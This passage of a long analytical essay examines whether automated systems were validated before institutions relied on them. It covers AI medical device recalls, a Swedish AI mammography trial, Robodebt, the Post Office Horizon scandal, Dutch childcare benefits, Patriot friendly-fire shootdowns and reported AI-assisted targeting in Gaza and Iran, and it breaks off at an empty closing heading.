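*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall records. It found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. After adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period, devices with no reported clinical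 validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with validated devices. If 4% of validated devices had a recall, for example, that ratio would imply recalls for about 10% of devices with no reported validation.

The 43% is easy to misread because a few devices had many recalls each, and nearly 97% of devices had none in their first year. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) covered 903 devices and reached a similar conclusion about missing clinical evidence, but the two studies must share many of the same devices, so neither independently confirms the other.

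Neither study shows that a clinical trial would have prevented the recalls. Manufacturers who skip trials may also be careless in other ways. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies, which made about half the devices, accounted for 92% of recalls. Recalls, like incident reports, miss faults that nobody notices.

An ineffective tool can stay in use for years, as happened with computer-aided detection for mammograms, an older technology that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. The FDA approved the software in 1998. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra for it in 2002, and it spread rapidly on sparse evidence, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). The study, published 17 years after approval, compared results with and without the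 software on more than 625,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists. Kaiser Permanente Washington's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) reports that the software improved no measure of accuracy, raised costs and may have caused radiologists to miss cancers.

### Language-model tools

Tools built on language models are harder to validate in this way. Epic's model produces one number, which researchers can compare with one outcome, but a note-writing assistant produces a page of text, in which one missing allergy may matter more than several clumsy sentences. A medical search tool has to answer questions that nobody listed in advance. A trial that measured only how much time an assistant saved doctors would not reveal such errors.

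*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, assesses open-ended diagnosis separately from tasks in which software flags findings in images or during procedures. Among the flagging tasks, it finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, both of which have randomised trials. Those trials provide little evidence about chatbots that suggest diagnoses. Some language-model tools can still be tested with the older methods. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* mentions a team that uses language models to search clinical notes for signs of sepsis, and researchers could test its output on the same patients as Epic's sepsis algorithm.

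People can also start using a tool without a decision to adopt it. The UN's scientific panel observed that people already consult general-purpose systems about possible diagnoses. If a hospital approves such a system for paperwork, its staff may therefore start using it for diagnosis too, with no trial of that use and no record of when it began.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, researchers tested an AI tool for breast screening in a randomised trial before recommending it for wider use. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, first ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next. It correctly located 83 that radiologists might have caught, which suggested a possible 19% reduction in interval cancers.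 The system used in the trial had also been tested on images from more than ten countries, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, the AI marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. The researchers analysed safety after the first 80,033 women and found no sign that detection had declined, while the reading workload had fallen by 44%.

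Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods gave the all-clear to 98.5% of women without cancer. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group screened without it. This 12% reduction could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed mainly to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so, with an upper confidence limit of 18%.

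The rise in sensitivity does not prove that patients benefit. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced later, and some might never have caused illness. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial did not measure deaths. It covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, so a hospital with different equipment would still need its own validation.

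Several circumstances made it possible to run the trial first. A national programme already invited women to the same procedure regularly, and double reading gave the researchers a clear standard for comparison. They could count interval cancers as an outcome within two years. Public and charitable money paid for the work, so the trial didn't depend on a manufacturer's willingness to delay sales. A radiologist still read every image, which limited the danger to women in the AI group.

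Sepsis tools are harder to test because doctors disagree about how to define sepsis, and treatment changes the outcome that the tool is trying to predict. Epic's model was also much easier to adopt than a new system because it came with record software that hospitals already owned. But MetroHealth randomised the alerts, and Mass General Brigham ran the model silently for months. Other hospitals could have done the same, which suggests that the order of adoption and validation depended more on what purchasers and regulators demanded than on technical obstacles.

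### Measured harm and unmeasured risk

None of these studies shows that patients died or were injured because hospitals adopted Epic's model too early. Wong, Otles and colleagues measured missed cases and false alarms, but a missed case harms a patient only if clinicians would have acted sooner without the tool. Clinicians might delay if they took the absence of an alert as reassurance, much as radiologists in experiments followed wrong suggestions. Recalls show that devices had faults, but the number of recalled units doesn't measure how many patients were injured.

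Early use did cause problems that people noticed. Staff spent time on false alarms, and MedCity News (2021) quotes a clinician who believed the alerts caused nurses "moral distress". Many doctors learned to ignore the alerts, and some hospitals switched the model off, according to STAT. Switching it off limited any harm and shows that some hospitals withdraw tools they find disappointing.

The lack of measured harm is weak evidence of safety, because few studies could have detected it. About 10% of patients with sepsis died in hospital at the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied. A randomised trial would need roughly 27,000 to 30,000 patients with sepsis to reliably detect a change from 10% to 9% or 11%. Their study had 7,401 and no comparison group. US hospitals admit about 1.7 million adults with sepsis each year, so if every hospital used such a tool, a change of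 one percentage point would mean about 17,000 deaths caused or prevented annually. Hospitals that already use the model could test whether it raises or lowers mortality by silencing its alerts for a randomly chosen half of their patients, as MetroHealth did.

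## Public inquiries into automated government decisions

Clinicians could ignore Epic's sepsis alerts, but people usually can't ignore a government's false claim that they owe it money. Australia's Robodebt scheme, the British Post Office's Horizon system and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal all involved such claims on a large scale. Official inquiries later obtained internal documents that show why each institution trusted the results.

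Robodebt's central rule was simple division, Horizon was accounting software, and the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model that learned from past cases. None of these systems was modern AI, but they are still evidence about delegation because in each case officials acted on a computer's output without establishing that it was reliable enough for that use.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

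Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with the annual totals that employers gave the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the department spread the employer's total evenly over the period of employment and treated the result as the person's real fortnightly income.

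Suppose a woman earns $26,000 between July and December and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights of the financial year, she receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives her an income of $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the department concludes that she was entitled to only $50 a fortnight. It demands 13 × $450, or $5,850, plus a 10% penalty of $585, although she owes nothing.

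The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) describes the case of Deanna Amato, who earned $24,811 in a year in which she left full-time work to study. The department averaged this to $949.05 a fortnight, claimed that she owed $2,924.28 plus a penalty, and took her tax refund of $1,709.87. When it later obtained records from her employer and bank, it found that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $486.64 in two others.

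Irregular earnings like Amato's were normal. Peter Whiteford analysed official data for the Royal Commission into the scheme and summarised the results on Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, the share whose income was stable all year ranged from under 3% on youth payments to 5–10% on parenting payments.

### The check that the department removed

Meers, Durvasula and colleagues explain in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that before Robodebt, compliance officers could use averaging only after every other method had failed. They first asked people for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from employers. Robodebt made averaging the default and left recipients to find the records themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held six years earlier.

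The department had been limited to about 20,000 reviews a year because it had to obtain payroll records, so it chose the most suspicious cases from roughly 300,000 discrepancies. With the new system, it sent about 20,000 letters a week. It expected to carry out 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017).

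The number of decisions rose almost fortyfold. The chance of error almost certainly rose too, because the department had given up its best evidence and moved on to less suspicious cases. Robodebt supports the part of the claim that institutions hand over decisions before anyone has shown that the replacement works, but not the part that errors become rarer while the stakes grow.

The department could easily have tested income averaging on its own records. It had years of files in which officers had obtained real payroll records, so it could have averaged the same people's incomes and counted the false debts. Glenn asked whether the department had modelled how many debts would be too high, and it had not. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted by barnoldlaw (2023) in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, says that nobody properly evaluated the 2015 pilots before the full launch. Only about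 40% of people in those pilots made contact, so the department could have predicted that it would average most people's incomes. By late January 2017 it had done so for 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

Humans were still involved in some decisions. A compliance officer left Amato two phone messages and applied the averaged figure less than an hour after the second. When she later questioned the debt, another officer did a quality check, found that the first had used the wrong start date, and cut the debt to $2,504.42, but still used averaging. Officers could correct mistakes but could not change the method, because the department's instructions told them to treat the averaged figure as accurate enough if the person supplied nothing better.

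### Why the warnings did not stop Robodebt

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal sent to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they prepared the proposal.

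By the end of 2016, newspapers had reported many demonstrably wrong debts. Glenn investigated and described several, including debts of $3,777 and $5,875 that fell to zero on review. But he concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS", the Department of Human Services. He also rejected the idea that the system had a 20% error rate. That figure was the share of people who owed nothing after explaining a discrepancy, and it was similar under the old manual process. It did not include false debts among people who never replied.

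The Ombudsman did not have all the relevant information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson of the Department of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. After that investigation, ministers cited Glenn's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Commission cleared four other people, and it did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

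Members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals also ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department corrected the debts in those cases but kept averaging other people's income. In August 2018 a law firm reached the same conclusion in draft advice, but nobody finalised the advice or acted on it. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that averages could not establish a debt and Amato took the government to court. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) reports that the government conceded Amato's debt was unlawful.

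The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts worth $1.751 billion. In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations, including publishing the rules behind automated decisions and creating a body to audit them. Some people went without food, and some died by suicide, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

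A class action had already produced a settlement of $112 million. Evidence from the Royal Commission led to a second settlement, of $548.5 million, which a judge approved in June 2026. It includes $475 million for about 125,000 people. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at over $2.4 billion, which matches the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. Most of that is money the government had no lawful basis to demand, so the total is a poor measure of the harm to recipients.

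### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, a computer system built by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm, to record sales and cash in its branches. Subpostmasters, who were self-employed and ran most of the branches, had to make their cash match Horizon's figure. In 2015, a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash to a second branch. The screen seemed to freeze, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the delivery again. After four presses in total, Horizon showed £32,000 delivered, so that branch appeared £24,000 short.

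When accounts were on paper, a subpostmaster could look for such an error in the branch's own books, but only the Post Office and Fujitsu could examine Horizon's full transaction data. In 2005 the Post Office stopped letting branches set a disputed shortfall aside in a separate account. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, so subpostmasters had to pay the shortfall or accept it as a debt before they could start the next trading period. To stay open, some signed accounts they knew were wrong, and the Post Office could prosecute them for false accounting.

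English law made these cases harder to defend. A 1984 act had required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal court to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999 because it was cumbersome and most computer records are correct. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. A subpostmaster who wanted to challenge Horizon needed records of its faults, but the prosecution or its supplier held them. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

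The presumption can mislead even when a system rarely fails. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce 12 accounts a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000, or about 14 a year. If thefts are equally rare, the software causes half of all unexplained shortfalls, even though 99.99% of accounts are free of such errors. A prosecutor sees only the accounts with shortfalls, so the system's overall accuracy is little evidence of a defendant's guilt.

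Each subpostmaster who complained seemed to be an isolated case, and several recall that the Post Office's helpline told them nobody else had the problem. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. Convicted subpostmasters did not receive a copy of the barrister's advice until 2020.

Alan Bates and 554 other claimants sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled on its Horizon software in *Bates v Post Office*. He found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts, that its original version was "not remotely robust", and that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. He also found the version then in use far more robust, but people had already been convicted on evidence from the earlier versions.

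More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted in cases that used Horizon evidence, and a 2024 Act of Parliament quashed most of the convictions. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, and in July 2026 it had still not finished reviewing those prosecutions, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

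The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, covering the human impact of the scandal and compensation. *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* (Scottish Legal News) reports that at least 13 people are thought to have killed themselves as a result of the scandal and at least 59 more contemplated it. The inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) adds that some victims died before they received compensation. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes claims that were still slow and adversarial years after the judgment. *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report* attributes the suffering to "misplaced reliance upon the dependability and accuracy of Horizon", which faults the Post Office's trust in the system as well as the code.

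### Dutch childcare benefits

In the Netherlands, the tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance, and parents pay the rest of the bill themselves. For years, if parents could not prove that they had paid their whole share, the authority reduced their entitlement for the year to zero. For example, a family with childcare costs of €15,000 might receive a benefit of €12,000 and have to pay the other €3,000. If the parents could document only €2,500 of their share, they had to repay all €12,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount.

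From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and its staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff were not told why an application had scored highly. They could request documents but could not judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had wrongly kept records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

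Many victims came under suspicion in other ways. In 2014 the tax authority stopped payments to about 300 families because it suspected fraud at the childminding agency they used, without first assessing each family's case. The National Ombudsman called this disproportionate in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote in an internal memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow her advice. Parents who protested struggled to be believed, partly because the authority had already labelled many of them fraudsters and partly because the courts kept ruling in its favour.

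A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also Parliament for passing a harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding the harshest reading of it. The government resigned the following month. A broader parliamentary inquiry into anti-fraud policy published its report, *Blind to People and the Law*, in February 2024. Tens of thousands of parents have qualified for compensation of at least €30,000 each. Many had lost their savings or homes, and some families broke up.

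### How much of the harm came from software

| | Robodebt | Horizon | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer's output | Averaged fortnightly income | Cash a branch should hold | Risk score |
| Check lost or weakened | Officers obtained payroll records | Branches could trace and dispute shortfalls | Staff knew the reason for a suspicion |
| What people had to prove | Their earnings years earlier | That Horizon was at fault | That they had paid their full share |
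| What made an error so costly | Penalties, debt collectors, seized tax refunds | Personal liability and prosecution | Repayment of a whole year's benefit |

Robodebt comes close to a test of what happens without the software, because the department applied the same approach by hand for a year before the online launch and investigated about 100,000 discrepancies. The false debts came from the averaging rule, and automation mainly increased the number of people affected. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes another form of averaging, income apportionment, which the welfare agency also used where the law did not permit it, so the legal mistake was not peculiar to Robodebt. The Royal Commission still considered automation a key factor in the harm, and the scheme could hardly have reached 20,000 people a week without it.

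The harm from Horizon depended more on software, since many of the shortfalls would not have existed without its faults. But the contracts, the prosecutions and the legal presumption made the harm as severe as it was. A false shortfall of £24,000 need not send anyone to prison. If the Post Office had investigated its own system when several branches reported the same problem, most victims would have suffered only a few stressful weeks.

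Software mattered least in the Dutch case. The all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families however they were selected, and in 2014 officials selected about 300 without using the scoring model. The model made the harm more unequal by directing suspicion at foreigners.

Nobody can assign each cause a percentage, because the causes multiply one another. The cases share a reversed burden of proof, in which the person had to disprove the computer's output and the institution did not have to confirm it. This made individual errors more damaging. It also hid them, because the institution could count a decision as correct whenever the person did not respond. If 100 people receive false debts and 40 contest them, even a perfect appeals process records only 40 of the 100 errors.

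Financial incentives discouraged checking. The Australian government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years from the budget package that included Robodebt, mostly by matching income records. Restoring the payroll check would have removed the saving. The institutions also bore few of the losses from their mistakes until courts or inquiries forced them to, as in the models where a delegator checks too little because the losses fall on others.

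### What inquiries can and cannot establish

Operation Myrtleford used thousands of documents and more than 40 witnesses to establish what particular officials knew and whom they misled. An outside researcher with the department's data could have found that averaging was inaccurate, but not that lawyers had warned against it before the scheme began.

Official investigations can also be wrong. Glenn examined Robodebt while it was running and judged its debts accurate on the available information. Six years later, the Royal Commission, which had stronger powers and the benefit of hindsight, condemned the same method. Hindsight can also mislead, because a warning that looks decisive afterwards may have been one of dozens a manager received. That is a weak excuse for Robodebt, where several independent sources gave similar legal warnings over five years.

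Because inquiries examine only failures, they cannot show how often automation works well. About 8% of the people who received debt notices from the department in 2016 got them through Robodebt's online system, and no royal commission examined the other notices. Meers and colleagues contrast the online system with two older ones, one for reporting fortnightly earnings and one for filing tax returns. Both also relied on people to enter their own figures, but the figures were recent, and people knew in advance which records to keep.

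### Whether later systems applied the lessons

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other requirements. In 2022 a change in the law, which the employment department had itself developed, gave officials discretion to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling payments. The department did not build the change into its policies, processes and systems. The software went on cancelling payments without anyone exercising the discretion, and 964 people unlawfully lost their income support before the cancellations stopped in July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 report *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examined why the department had left the change out and why it took so long to notice.

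That was a year after the Royal Commission reported, so the department had not applied its lessons to this system in time. Still, far fewer people lost money than under Robodebt, and the department stopped the cancellations without a court case forcing it to. Like Robodebt, the framework applied fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

Amsterdam built a machine-learning model to select welfare applications for closer investigation, the kind of decision that went wrong in the childcare scandal. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the city left out nationality and corrected the model when tests showed a bias against applicants with a migrant background. In a 2023 trial on real applications, the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often, and it selected cases no better than the city's own staff. Amsterdam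 abandoned the project and left the selection to its caseworkers.

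## Investigations of automated weapons and AI-assisted targeting

A mistaken missile launch can't be reversed, unlike a false debt, which a government can repay. Armed forces often respond to worries about automated weapons by promising that people will remain in control. Investigations of past mistakes show how much control crews had when they had a minute to decide. Reports on recent wars raise the same question about software that proposes thousands of targets.

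### How a Patriot battery decides

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks each object in the sky, and its software classifies the object by flight path and other characteristics. One of these is whether the object answers the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not reply, just as an enemy missile would not.

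John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's scale of automation.

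Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and tracks are harder to classify. Early studies found its software too unreliable in ambiguous situations, so when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units in its guidance not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew too fast for step-by-step human control. According to Hawley, the Army then came to trust the mode too widely, while cutting crews' training and experience. He warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper.

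### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

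The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The board thought that criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have would have been much narrower. It also concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it.

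The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

The crew had about a minute to decide. According to FlightGlobal, they were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which encourages automation bias. The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

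An investigation by US Central Command, which ran the war, also blamed the transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board did not dispute that the crew had followed the rules, but it also criticised the rules. A person approved the launch, but this added little protection because almost everything the crew knew about the track came from the system they were supposed to check.

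### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley writes that batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile. A command centre accepted the report, and a second battery then made the same mistake. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. US missiles shot down the jet, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

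*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could create false missile tracks. If this interference affected both batteries, the second battery's report did not independently confirm the first. Hawley adds that the interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18.

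Accounts of the order to fire differ. The Washington Post, citing Central Command's summary, reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare. Because the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode, a ready launcher would fire without a further order. If Hawley is right, the officer removed the new safeguard without realising that this would authorise an attack.

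### Known faults and rare missiles

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. The task force found that the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had permanently fixed it. It also found that a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". *Machine Failing* reports that operational testing had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army had neither corrected the problem nor included it in operators' training.

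That is direct evidence that the Army delegated more to Patriot than the system's reliability justified, since it already had test results showing the weakness. None of these investigations measured Patriot's error rate over time, so they don't show that its errors had become rarer while their consequences grew.

The task force also thought the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, which did not happen. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, but these were two of the 11 targets they fired at, or 18%. Because aircraft far outnumbered missiles, a missile symbol on the screen was much less trustworthy than the low error rate per flight might suggest. A shortfall in Horizon was weak evidence of theft for the same reason.

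The task force recommended giving operators more control. *Machine Failing* questions whether even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because faulty identification left them little time or information to overrule the computer. Other remedies would have given crews better evidence. The task force proposed safe return corridors for aircraft, and the commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off. Either measure might have protected the Tornado without anyone having to make a better judgement in one minute.

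### The case for letting the machine fire

People can also die when a battery does not fire. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 soldiers at a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* attributes the failure to a software timing error. By contrast, the Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements in 2003 as successes and the ninth as a probable success. No Iraqi ballistic missile that threatened an area defended by Patriot caused any deaths or damage.

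Suppose that a missile will kill 28 people if the crew does nothing, and that firing at a friendly aircraft will kill two. If interception always works, firing reduces expected deaths whenever the chance that the radar track is a missile exceeds 2/30, or about 7%. If only one missile in ten would hit a crowded barracks and kill 28 people, and the rest would kill nobody, the threshold rises to about 42%. Either way, a crew might be right to fire before it is sure. But this reasoning applies only if the crew must decide at once, and in the Tornado's case a short wait would probably have revealed the mistake.

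Hawley also supports near-autonomous defence against a large missile attack, which could overwhelm people trying to supervise every engagement closely. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force banned Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for approval. Luckily, no more missiles came. The decision shows that a military can withdraw autonomy within days of a failure, and that doing so can leave troops less protected.

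People make similar mistakes without an automatic firing mode. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea. Task & Purpose reports that investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the ship's group had faced constant missile and drone threats, but that officials said the shootdown was preventable. These investigations do not provide the number of correct and incorrect decisions made with and without automatic firing, which a fair comparison would need.

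### What +972 alleged about Lavender

Targeting software proposes people or places to attack, and officers decide what to do with the proposals. *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), an investigation +972 Magazine published with the Hebrew site Local Call, alleged that the Israeli military had delegated much of this work to AI in Gaza. The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

Officers said that a system called Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be one. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the results. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior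 militant, checking only that the target was a man.

If these claims are true, the army carried out a form of validation. A sample of 300 would put the accuracy between about 87% and 93%, so sample size was not the main weakness. But the officers also said the army sometimes lowered the score needed to mark someone, which would make the earlier result unreliable. One said the training data included civil defence workers.

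At an error rate of 10%, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 marked by mistake. The number of deaths could differ from this, because the list changed, the army did not necessarily attack everyone on it, and strikes on homes also killed relatives. Two officers said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so even a strike on a correctly identified militant could kill many civilians.

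The alleged check would have caught the error if Lavender had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a man who was using a militant's old phone, a mistake one officer called common. The same officer still preferred the system to the judgement of soldiers who had just lost friends. That is a serious argument for automation in principle, but supporting it would require comparing the system's error rate with the soldiers'.

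### What the military denied, and what is established

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) prints the military's denial that it used an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. The military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts must independently examine each target and officers must assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

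Both sides therefore accept that a tool existed and that it organised information about suspected militants. In November 2023 the military had also acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The error rate, the 20-second reviews and the approval to rely on Lavender remain allegations. Dawn carried a report that the US government had not verified them. The military's directives do not prove that analysts followed them.

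In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) suggests that the military described how the process should work, while the officers described how it worked in practice. He notes that the air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that about ten military lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time and doubts that they could have reviewed them carefully.

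His figures imply that each lawyer had about 17 minutes per target, which is short but much longer than 20 seconds. Some targets may have been approved before the war, and the first 100 hours came before the alleged decision to rely on Lavender. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to Elliott that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that claims from unnamed sources should be treated with more caution. Elliott's reconciliation is plausible, but the pace of bombing does not confirm what the officers said about Lavender.

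### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

In September, Bloomberg reported that Maven, a US AI-supported targeting system, had recommended the site of a strike on an Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account, which cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, but the headline mentions only AI.

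The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, so AI's role had not been officially established. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may not have checked the recommendation against anything else. Analysts using the same outdated images could have made the same mistake without AI, although a slower process might have given them more chances to notice the school.

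US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An AI tool could catch this kind of error if it compares each target with recent images, but it would probably repeat the error if it relies on the same outdated records.

### When human approval is a real check

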